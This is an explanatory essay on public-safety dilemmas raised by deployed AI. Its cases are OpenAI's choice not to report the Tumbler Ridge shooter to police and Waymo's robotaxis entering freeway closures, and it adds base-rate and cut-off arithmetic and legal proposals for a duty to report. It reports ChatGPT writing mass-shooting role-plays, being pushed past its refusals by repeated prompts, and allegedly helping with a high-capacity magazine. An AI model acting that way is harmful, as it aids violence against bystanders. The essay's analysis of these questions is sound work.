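# Public-safety dilemmas raised by deployed AI systems, and who should decide them

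## What a public-safety dilemma with AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now talk with hundreds of millions of people and carry passengers through American cities without a human driver. A deployed AI system is one in use outside the laboratory, where it can affect its users and other people. A public-safety dilemma is a choice about such a system in which every option leaves some people exposed to harm or takes something of value from them, such as their privacy or their access to help.

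In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned an account it had found while searching for violent activity, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company then required before telling them. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

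On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure six days earlier, and the department judged such repeated incursions an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars hit nobody. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, though the human figures cover only surface streets, not freeways.

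### Three questions

Arguments about cases like these tend to run together three questions:

1. What should the system, or the company running it, do? OpenAI could have left the account alone, banned it, or made a police referral, which is a company's report of a user to a law enforcement agency on its own initiative. A car that cannot tell whether a lane is open can carry on, slow down or stop.
2. How much risk is acceptable? Acceptable risk is the level that a decision-maker is willing to leave in place, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it.
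3. Who has the authority to answer?

People can agree on what an AI company should have done and still disagree about who should decide. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has criticized the company's conduct, calling its later apology "grossly insufficient". He has also said that there should be a national threshold for AI companies. This second complaint is about who decides, and it would stand even if those employees had chosen well.

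Better measurement also won't determine how much risk is acceptable. Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It makes that judgement separately, before releasing software, through internal approval guidelines and a "safety case", a structured argument that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Separating the judgement from the measurement is standard practice in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptability first, then estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, and then compares the two. If it chose the criteria after seeing the estimate, it could make nearly any result look acceptable.

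An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the main case against leaving these judgements to developers. It argues that companies lack independence and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them, so the public has little reason to accept even their sincere answers. Other scholars cited in the essay reply that the companies have the expertise and resources, and that no other arrangement is realistic. The question of who should decide is hard in large part because both points can be true.

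### Hazard, risk and error

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the definition of a hazard from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety: a state of the system that, combined with the worst surrounding conditions, will lead to an accident. A driverless car moving at speed inside a closed lane is a hazard whether or not a road crew is there. California's complaint was about the state the cars kept getting into, so the absence of injuries on 5 November does not answer it.

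Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international safety guideline that Ziosi and colleagues follow. Waymo's figures cover two levels of severity, and quoting only one would describe only part of the risk. Its cars are involved in 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark, and in 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21.

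Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. At Waymo's crash rates, the 271.3 million driverless miles it had logged by June 2026 would include about 180 crashes in which somebody was hurt, regardless of fault, and about three with a serious injury or worse. Anyone who calls the cars safe enough is accepting roughly that many crashes, and more as the fleet grows.

An error of judgement can be a false positive or a false negative. A false positive is a harmless person, request or situation treated as dangerous, as when a company reports a novelist to the police over a murder scene. A false negative is a dangerous one treated as harmless, as when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Chatbot companies have many chances to make false positives because people bring up violence when they ask about the news, write fiction, discuss history or express fear, as OpenAI's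 *Our commitment to community safety* points out.

False positives can ruin people, even though they can sound like a small inconvenience in exchange for safety. Dobbe describes the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of those families fell deep into debt, and some had to give up their homes.

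### Dilemmas and defects

Deciding when to report users to the police is a dilemma because a company that lowers its cut-off, with the same detection methods, will catch more people who are planning violence but also report more who are not. The burden falls on users whose angry or frightened messages now reach the police. OpenAI has made a change of this sort. O'Leary wrote that under its newer, more flexible criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

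A plain defect differs from a dilemma because the developer can fix it without making anyone else worse off. One test is whether anyone would have grounds to object to a repair that worked perfectly. Nobody benefits when a car fails to notice a row of cones. Waymo recalled its freeway-capable cars in July 2026 and gave this failure as one of two causes in its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The other cause was that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and too little to staying out of construction zones. This second cause resembles a dilemma, since the car had to rank one danger against another, but Waymo treated the ranking as a mistake and corrected it.

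Some cases are hard to classify as either a defect or a dilemma. Part of Waymo's remedy was to make a car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car will sometimes be wrong, and slowing on a freeway for no visible reason creates some danger for the drivers behind it. Similarly, O'Leary disclosed that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users had missed a second account opened by the Tumbler Ridge killer. That looks like a defect, since nobody has a right to evade a ban, but recognising returning users may require the company to know more about every new user.

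A defect can also become a dilemma while people wait for a lasting repair. Waymo finished installing the July recall's software on 29 June. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported that the company's cars were in a closed lane again in November and that it issued further recalls. Until a fix works, either road crews bear the risk or passengers lose their freeway rides, and some of those passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's published comparison can't show whether the passengers who switch are in more danger, because it excludes freeways.

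Sometimes no part of the system is broken. Dobbe's first lesson from Leveson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because safety depends on the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules in which a component works. OpenAI's handling of the first account fits this lesson. The automated system detected the account, human reviewers read the conversations, and the company applied its rule and decided not to call, so more reliable software would not have changed the decision.

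In public arguments, both companies and their critics can benefit from confusing defects with dilemmas. A company that calls a defect a hard trade-off has an excuse not to fix it, while a critic who calls a dilemma a defect can demand a fix without saying who would be worse off as a result.

### What deployment changes

Doctors, taxi drivers and police officers faced choices of this kind long before chatbots existed. A doctor who misjudges a patient makes one mistake, and another doctor may judge differently, but a company that writes a poor rule into a deployed AI system repeats the mistake wherever the same situation comes up. Waymo's July recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into the same kind of closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven unconnected human drivers would be very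 unlikely to do that in one day. Uniformity also makes mistakes faster to correct. Waymo updated its entire fleet in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain a city's drivers.

Scale also makes rare events regular. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. With that many users, something that happens to one in ten million each week happens 70 times a week and more than 3,600 times a year. Real counts can be far higher. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. This is not a count of offenders, since one person can prompt several reports. But no company can treat 700 reports a day as exceptions, so it needs a standing rule, which will sometimes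 be wrong.

Deployed AI systems also affect people who never agreed to the risk. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car, but the crew repaving Route 101 and the pupils of a school in Tumbler Ridge made no such choice. Outsiders can also benefit. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than its human benchmark predicts, so people on foot in its cities appear to be safer because of its cars. But that average gain doesn't protect a road worker standing in a lane that the cars keep entering, and the worker can fairly ask why they should bear that risk for other people's safety.

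Lastly, the developer holds most of the evidence. Once the killer's name was public, only OpenAI could search its records for a second account. Driverless cars are easier to inspect because federal rules require their operators to report crashes, but a crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. No other company's mileage was available. Even with mileage data, a table of injury crashes leaves out incidents such as a car driving through a closed lane without hitting anything.

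### Deciding before harm and after it

A society can deal with a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, through permits, rules and built-in safeguards, or afterwards, through recalls and lawsuits. The responses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, include both. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Two proposed changes to the law are meant to address future cases. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge Canada to bring consumer chatbots under a planned law on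 online harm.

Policymakers can decide early by setting a fixed rule that requires particular conduct, or by requiring companies to assess and manage their own risks. Most current AI policy takes the second approach, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay. Either way, somebody has to act on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who move too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The freeway order sits between the two, since California acted after repeated incidents but without waiting for an injury. Regulators can act at that point when a hazard is visible, like a car among the cones, but a private conversation gives outsiders no such warning.

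An advantage of deciding late is that the facts are known. A court can examine what a company knew and did, and can order it to compensate the people it harmed, though it cannot undo a death. But some mistakes are more likely to reach a court than others. A bereaved family knows what it has lost, while a user whose harmless messages went to the police may never find out why an officer came to the door. False positives therefore probably produce fewer lawsuits than false negatives, and a company that set its cut-off only by the lawsuits it feared would have reason to report too many people.

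## How a chatbot company decides to call the police

OpenAI has described how it decides whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Software flags a conversation, and employees read it. The company may ban the account, and investigators consider whether to refer the case to the police. In a small number of cases, OpenAI contacts the authorities. At each step, someone has to judge a stranger on incomplete evidence.

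### From a flagged message to a police officer

Software screens conversations first because no staff could read them all. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These tools can't determine whether the person typing owns a gun or is drafting a screenplay, and OpenAI accepts that they may detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. A message can also look alarming only as part of a long conversation. Somebody at the company has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it, and reviewers are unlikely ever to see one that falls below that threshold. O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would reassess these automated thresholds periodically.

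Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer examination. They understand tone and context better than the software, but they see only what the user chose to type. They have nobody to ask about the user, whereas a teacher worried about a pupil can talk to the parents. OpenAI also limits how much user information they can see, to protect privacy.

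Reviewers also have little time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. To one worker, Sarah, the job felt like reading people's diaries. Human review may shrink further, because OpenAI plans to encrypt conversations so that even its staff can't read them, fully automate detection, and let a "small, highly vetted team" see only the most serious cases. This would give users more privacy and leave more of the decisions to software alone.

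Banning an account is an easier decision than calling the police, because OpenAI only has to find that the user broke its rules, not predict what they will do next. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, goes no further than a ban, and the user can appeal. A ban stops the user from getting ChatGPT's help with a plan, unless they open another account. But it doesn't remove the person's anger or weapons, and OpenAI loses its best evidence of what they are thinking. In December 2026 OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses, which give it options short of a ban.

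A police referral requires a prediction. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its investigators examine the case in more depth and assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's public description leaves out the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much weight investigators give to, say, a named target or a mention of a rifle. The investigators have no access to the user's medical history or to police records.

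Once OpenAI decides to refer someone, it has to work out which police force to contact and what to hand over. When the company publicized its policy in 2025, Futurism asked how it would find users' precise locations and how it would guard against swatting, in which a hoaxer poses as someone else and makes violent threats so that armed police go to that person's home. Officers can check their own records and visit the person, but they depend on the company for the conversation. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the defence lawyer in a Brazilian case argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who can't see the replies may not realise that a violent line was part of a role-play, or that the chatbot had suggested it.

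### What happened before and after Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar discussed mass murder with ChatGPT for well over a year. In December 2024 she told it that she wanted to "go on like, a historical shooting", according to *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which describes conversations that became public in court filings two years later. In May 2025 ChatGPT wrote scenes in which imagined victims in a shopping mall begged for their lives. It often refused her requests at first, but she could often get past a refusal by repeating the prompt.

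Over several days in June 2025 she described scenarios of gun violence, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Some of the dozen or so employees who reviewed the conversations saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

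Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. Several months before the shooting, she told it that she owned semiautomatic rifles, which bears directly on whether a threat is credible. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She wounded 27 other people. OpenAI discovered her newer account only after the police released her name, and then gave them the account.

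Canadian ministers called OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks later and said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed them. In a letter that followed on 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack but may still pose a risk of imminent violence. She also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

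O'Leary said only that the criteria had changed "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before 10 February, it could have applied the new test to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary's letter did not mention any review of old bans.

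Companies and officials agree on most of this sequence, but the lawsuits make further allegations. Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia accuse OpenAI of negligence, and the courts have not yet ruled. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, the plaintiffs say in their filings that Van Rootselaar carried out a scenario she had played out dozens of times with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot helped her with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine. They also cite a conversation in spring 2025 in which she revealed violent thoughts, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*.

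The chat logs are good evidence of what she and the chatbot wrote, but they aren't enough to show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, or that a call to the police would have stopped it. OpenAI stresses that the chatbot encouraged her more than 500 times to seek outside help. This suggests that ChatGPT was not simply egging her on, but also that it repeatedly detected distress in someone the company never reported.

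### Whether the rule failed or the people applying it

It is hard to say whether OpenAI's leaders misapplied a good rule or correctly applied a bad one, partly because the company has worded the rule in different ways. In 2025 it told users that it might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A spokesperson quoted by The Decoder later spoke of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote of "credible and imminent planning". A person can be a serious risk without having a plan, so the employees who saw an imminent risk and the leaders who saw no imminent planning could both have been right about the same conversations.

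The word "imminent" is also a problem. The killings came almost eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who said in June 2025 that an attack was not imminent, in the ordinary sense of the word, would have been correct. Yet O'Leary says the account would be referred under the current criteria, which still require imminent violence. Either reviewers now read "imminent" loosely, or they would refer the account because an attack looked imminent at the time. In the second case, they would have been wrong about the date, but the report would still have been worth making.

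There are reasons to read "imminent" strictly. Forecasts about the coming week are more reliable than forecasts about the coming year, and when an attack is close, a parent or doctor may not have time to notice and step in. But a company that waits until an attack is imminent loses the chance to alert the police when they would have the most time to act.

The best argument for a lower cut-off is what the police already knew. Officers had visited the Van Rootselaar home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken away the family's guns. OpenAI didn't know this history, and the police didn't know about the violent fantasies OpenAI had seen. A company doesn't need to be confident on its own evidence if its report can prompt officers to check their records. Eby has said that the killings "could have been prevented". That may well be true, but it depends on what officers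 would have done if they had received the role-plays in June 2025. They might have taken the guns away again, or filed the report without acting on it.

### Why most reports would be wrong

Reviewers have to identify a dangerous user before an attack, when the user's messages seem less obviously dangerous than they will afterward. How hard this is depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common dangerous cases are among all the users a company screens.

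The figures in this example are hypothetical and don't describe OpenAI's real system. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that 120 of them, or one in ten million, will commit a serious attack in the coming year. The company's software catches 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged case and uphold the flag for 80% of the attackers and only 0.1% of the harmless users.

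| Stage | Future attackers | Harmless users | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software | 108 | about 1.2 million | about 1 in 11,000 |
| After human review | about 86 | about 1,200 | about 1 in 15 |

So only about 7% of the people the company refers to the police would be attackers, even though each stage clears 99.9% of the harmless people who reach it. The process would also miss 34 attackers, 12 at the software stage and about 22 at review.

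Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. The odds that a random user is an attacker start at 1 to 10 million. A flag from the software multiplies those odds by 900, because the software is 900 times as likely to flag an attacker (90%) as a harmless user (0.1%). A reviewer's decision to keep the case multiplies them by another 800. Together, the two steps raise the odds 720,000-fold to 0.072 to 1, a probability of about 6.7%, so the user is still probably harmless.

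The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. With 1,200 future attackers instead of 120, about 42% of referrals would be right. If the reviewers kept 1% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of referrals would be right. The example is also generous to the company. Its 90% catch rate is optimistic, because many attackers will never tell a chatbot anything. It also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to be fooled by the cases that fooled the software than by any others, but a realistic piece of violent fiction could easily fool both.

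Reviewing each of the 1.2 million flagged users for ten minutes would also take 200,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 100 people. A company with a smaller team can either flag fewer people and miss more attackers, or review faster and make more mistakes.

A company may still be right to call the police. A one-in-fifteen chance of a mass killing is enormous by ordinary standards, and most people would want somebody to look into it. But the example shows that a company that reports users at this stage should expect to be wrong about most of them. The company should take that into account when deciding what to hand over to the police and how to describe the person.

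### Where to put the cut-off

How sure should a company be before it calls? Decision theory offers a simple answer, given two quantities. Let B be the benefit of a true report, meaning a report about someone who would otherwise have committed violence. Let C be the cost of a false one. If p is the probability that this user will commit violence, then a report brings the benefit B with probability p and the cost C with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

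pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so the company should refer the user when

p > C/(B + C)

Only the ratio between B and C matters, and the cut-off moves a long way as the ratio changes.

| Benefit of a true report compared with the cost of a false one | Refer when the probability of violence exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | about 9% |
| 100 times as large | about 1% |
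| 1,000 times as large | about 0.1% |

In the hypothetical example, where about 7% of referrals are right, the whole batch is worth sending if the benefit of one correct referral outweighs the harm of about 14 wrong ones. Many people would readily accept that trade-off. But the cut-off applies to each user, not to the batch. A batch that averages 7% may contain some users whose referrals have a 40% chance of being right and many whose chance is only 0.1%, so a batch with a good average can still include many referrals that nobody should have made.

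Suppose that, after a tragedy, the company tells its reviewers to report users more readily. They now report 95% of the attackers they review instead of 80%, but also 1% of the harmless users instead of 0.1%. The company reports about 16 more attackers and about 10,800 more harmless people, or about 670 additional false reports for each additional attacker. The looser rule therefore makes sense only if the benefit of a true report is at least 670 times the harm of a false one.

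Experts can't simply estimate B and C. B is hard to estimate because it depends on whether the police can act on a report. Even a true report about an attack that would kill eight people saves nobody if they can't. If officers can prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about, B is a tenth of what it would be if they could prevent them all, and a cut-off of 1% rises to about 9%. When police already know the person, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, they may learn something decisive from the chats or little that changes what they can lawfully do, and the company has no good way to know which.

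The harm from a false report varies even more. It may be only an awkward conversation on the doorstep, but it can be much worse for a user in psychosis. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) records the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a persona in ChatGPT that he called Juliet. He threatened OpenAI's staff, and police shot him during a violent episode. The OECD's account does not suggest that OpenAI had reported him, and he was not a harmless user misjudged as dangerous. But his death shows how badly a police visit to a person in psychosis can end, and people in that state are likely to write messages that software flags.

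A policy of reporting users to the police can harm users whom the company never reports. People who fear that an honest message might bring an officer to their door may stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, and the chatbot then can't steer them towards help. This harm comes from having the policy at all and hardly changes with one more report, so a formula that weighs reports one at a time will tend to leave it out.

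A critic could reject the whole calculation and argue that people have a right not to have a company report their private words to the state. They could forfeit that right by doing something wrong, but a benefit to strangers, however large, wouldn't override it. The critic has a point about harmless users, who did nothing except resemble somebody dangerous. But this view is hard to defend when a user threatens a named child, because almost everyone thinks the company should then call the police, even if it may be mistaken. Most people seem to hold a position in between, that a company should protect privacy until the danger reaches some threshold, which they then need to specify.

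The formula also assumes that every false report does only harm, which is too pessimistic. A user who would never have hurt anyone may still be in crisis, and a careful visit from an officer with mental health training could help. The quality of the local police therefore affects both B and C, which is a reason not to use the same cut-off in every country.

OpenAI has not published a numerical cut-off. Phrases such as "credible and imminent" also set a threshold, but they don't reveal how many harmless people the company would report to avoid missing one attacker. A published number might suggest false precision, since no reviewer can tell a 3% risk from a 6% one. But a company can loosen or tighten a verbal test without outsiders noticing. Eby argues that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet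 them. A legal duty to report would at least make the choice public, though lawmakers would have no better estimates of B and C than the companies do.

### What OpenAI's figures leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals over possible violence between July and September 2026, Rijo reports. The company disclosed the total on 30 October and said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to an arrest or a charge, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not give the total number of users or conversations the referrals were drawn from.

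Without those details, readers can learn very little from the total about whether the cut-off is in the right place. If OpenAI's referrals were as accurate as those in the hypothetical example, about 13 of 200 would concern a real future attacker, compared with 100 if half were accurate. The published figure is consistent with either case. A rising total would be just as ambiguous, since it could result from more dangerous users, better detection or a looser test.

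OpenAI discloses more about government requests for user data than about its own referrals to the police. Its transparency page lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The lack of detail about referrals is harder to defend, because in those cases the company sends a user's words to the police without being asked.

To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases, one of which is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking is serious and can come before violence, but it is not obviously a "violent plot", so a breakdown by type of threat would help.

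The other case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo, the authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

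The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the accusation is wrong, a man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son over things he typed to a chatbot. Even a trial may not settle the question, because a court can decide whether he committed an offence but not whether he would have carried out an attack. Whenever the police step in early enough, a prevented killing can look the same as a false alarm, while a missed attacker is obvious. A company that learns only from its visible failures will therefore keep finding reasons to lower its cut-off for referrals.

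OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including the number of account bans or of referrals by country. For outsiders to judge the cut-off, OpenAI would also have to publish how many flagged cases its reviewers dismissed and what the police found when they followed up the rest. The police hold much of that information, so the company would have to ask them for it.

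## Whether the law should require reports to the police

OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that both countries let a company give the authorities a user's information in an emergency, but neither requires it to. Lawyers and politicians have since proposed several ways to change this. They disagree about who should judge a possible threat and how much the public should learn about the judgement.

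### One message under four sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a man in Winnipeg spends three evenings asking a chatbot for scenes in which a warehouse worker shoots his supervisor. On the third evening, he gives the supervisor a full name and adds that the supervisor would deserve it. He doesn't mention a date or access to a gun. He may be writing a story, venting about a real boss or working himself up to an attack. The chatbot company's software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it.

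Under company discretion, the present arrangement, the reviewer applies the company's own test. With no date and no weapon, the company will probably ban the man or leave him alone, and nobody outside will know there was a decision to make. The American Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' messages to the government, unless a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". If the Act covers chatbot conversations, as Van Dort assumes, a company that reports a serious but distant threat may be breaking it. Legislators might therefore have to change the law even to let companies choose to report earlier.

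The effect of a mandatory reporting law depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the law requires a report only when a threat is credible and imminent, the company can still lawfully say nothing about the man in Winnipeg. If it requires one whenever there are reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody may be killed, the reviewer can hardly rule out such grounds in his case, and a company that can be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, will report him. A narrow trigger therefore mostly compels reports that a careful company would make anyway, though it would still bind a careless one. A broad trigger covers the ambiguous cases, which produce most of the false positives. Van Dort, who wants a legal duty, concedes that it may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was not clearly imminent.

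A disclosure law would let the company decide whether to report a user to the police, but require it to publish its criteria and the number of users it reports. The law would not immediately make the supervisor in Winnipeg any safer. Any benefit would come later, when a legislator or a journalist reads the criteria and objects that they give too little weight to a named target. Someone planning an attack could also read the criteria and leave out the details that would prompt a report.

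The fourth design puts an independent body between the company and the police. Van Dort proposes a tipline backed by experts, who would decide whether officers should see a case. How much they could help the supervisor depends on what the law lets them look up. If they see only the chat, they have the same information as the company's reviewers, but better training. If they can check whether the man owns a gun, whether officers have visited him before and whether he works for someone of that name, they may be able to decide within hours. But the state would then be running background checks on people who have committed no crime, most of them harmless, and somebody would have to decide how long to keep the files.

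### What therapists, doctors and banks must report

Supporters of a duty can point to professions that already have one. The best-known example began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

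Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Lawyers often call this a duty to warn, a legal duty to act when one learns that a person threatens serious harm to another.

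British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI also rests on California law. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied the case's central duty, to warn the police, to an AI company. The comparison with a therapist is weak in several ways. A therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions, and a court can compare the therapist's judgement with what a competent colleague would have done. People who review chat logs have no settled professional standards. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Winnipeg man's supervisor, whom he named, might count as such a victim, but the imaginary shoppers in Van Rootselaar's role-plays would not.

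In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but Tatiana Tarasoff was still killed. This is another reason not to treat a police report as the same thing as protection.

Doctors in Canada must report suspected child abuse, and internet providers must report child sexual abuse material on their systems. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI companies are in a different position. A doctor who reports a suspicious bruise has seen signs of harm that may already have happened, whereas a chatbot company has to predict harm from what users write.

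Van Dort still thinks the American law on child sexual abuse material is a useful model. A provider that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs and which forwards reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeat violations. But an abuse image is usually itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it against known files. No one can compile a similar list of threats, because the same sentence can be a plan in one conversation and fictional dialogue in another.

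That law also doesn't require providers to search for anything, so a company that never looks has nothing to report. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account only because it had chosen to look for violent activity. If legislators copied that law and required companies to report only what they already know about, companies would have a reason to look less. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to look, but the state would then be ordering them to monitor private conversations.

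The closest precedent for an independent sorting body is in banking. Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a federal agency, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which decides whether to pass the information to the police. But a bank has checked its customer's identity, often holds years of records and reports something the customer has done. Financial investigators can often spend weeks on a case. An agency that handled threats of murder might act too late if it took that long, so it would need staff working at night and at weekends, probably in several languages.

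### The argument over a duty

A legal duty to report could be justified even if OpenAI already reports enough people. A chatbot company has a commercial reason to report too little, since customers who expect to be reported may leave, and a legal reason to report too much, since bereaved families sue. Neither reason concerns the right balance between a user's privacy and a stranger's life. A legislature can set that balance in public, apply it to every company and change it if voters object. Eby has argued that a clear legal threshold would also protect the companies, because nobody could blame them over privacy when "They're just following the law", according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

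Diab's main objection is that AI companies lack the context to judge a threat. Professionals who assess violent people consider intent, capability and inclination, using the person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and even they find it hard. A company has only "fragments of language". Diab expects that companies under a legal duty to report would protect themselves by reporting anything doubtful, leaving the police to supply the missing context case by case. He also shares the worry that users would stop confiding in chatbots.

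This is a good reason to doubt a company's judgement, but it applies equally when the company decides to stay silent. If OpenAI knows too little to judge whether the man in Winnipeg is dangerous, it can't rule out that he is. Diab would rather have companies develop voluntary standards with police and health professionals, but that leaves the final decision with the companies, which he considers poorly equipped to make it. Missing context looks more like a reason to pass the message to somebody who can find that context, as long as there aren't too many messages.

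Much depends on how many reports the police would receive. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that the police "don't have the capacity" to receive every suspicion. In the hypothetical example in the previous section, the police would receive about 12,000 mistaken reports a year under the looser review rule, but 1.2 million if the company forwarded everything its software flagged. Police forces around the world could probably cope with 12,000 but could not cope with 1.2 million. A company that feared fines for failing to report might be tempted to skip the human review, so a workable duty would have to require that review, and perhaps penalise careless reports as well as failures to report.

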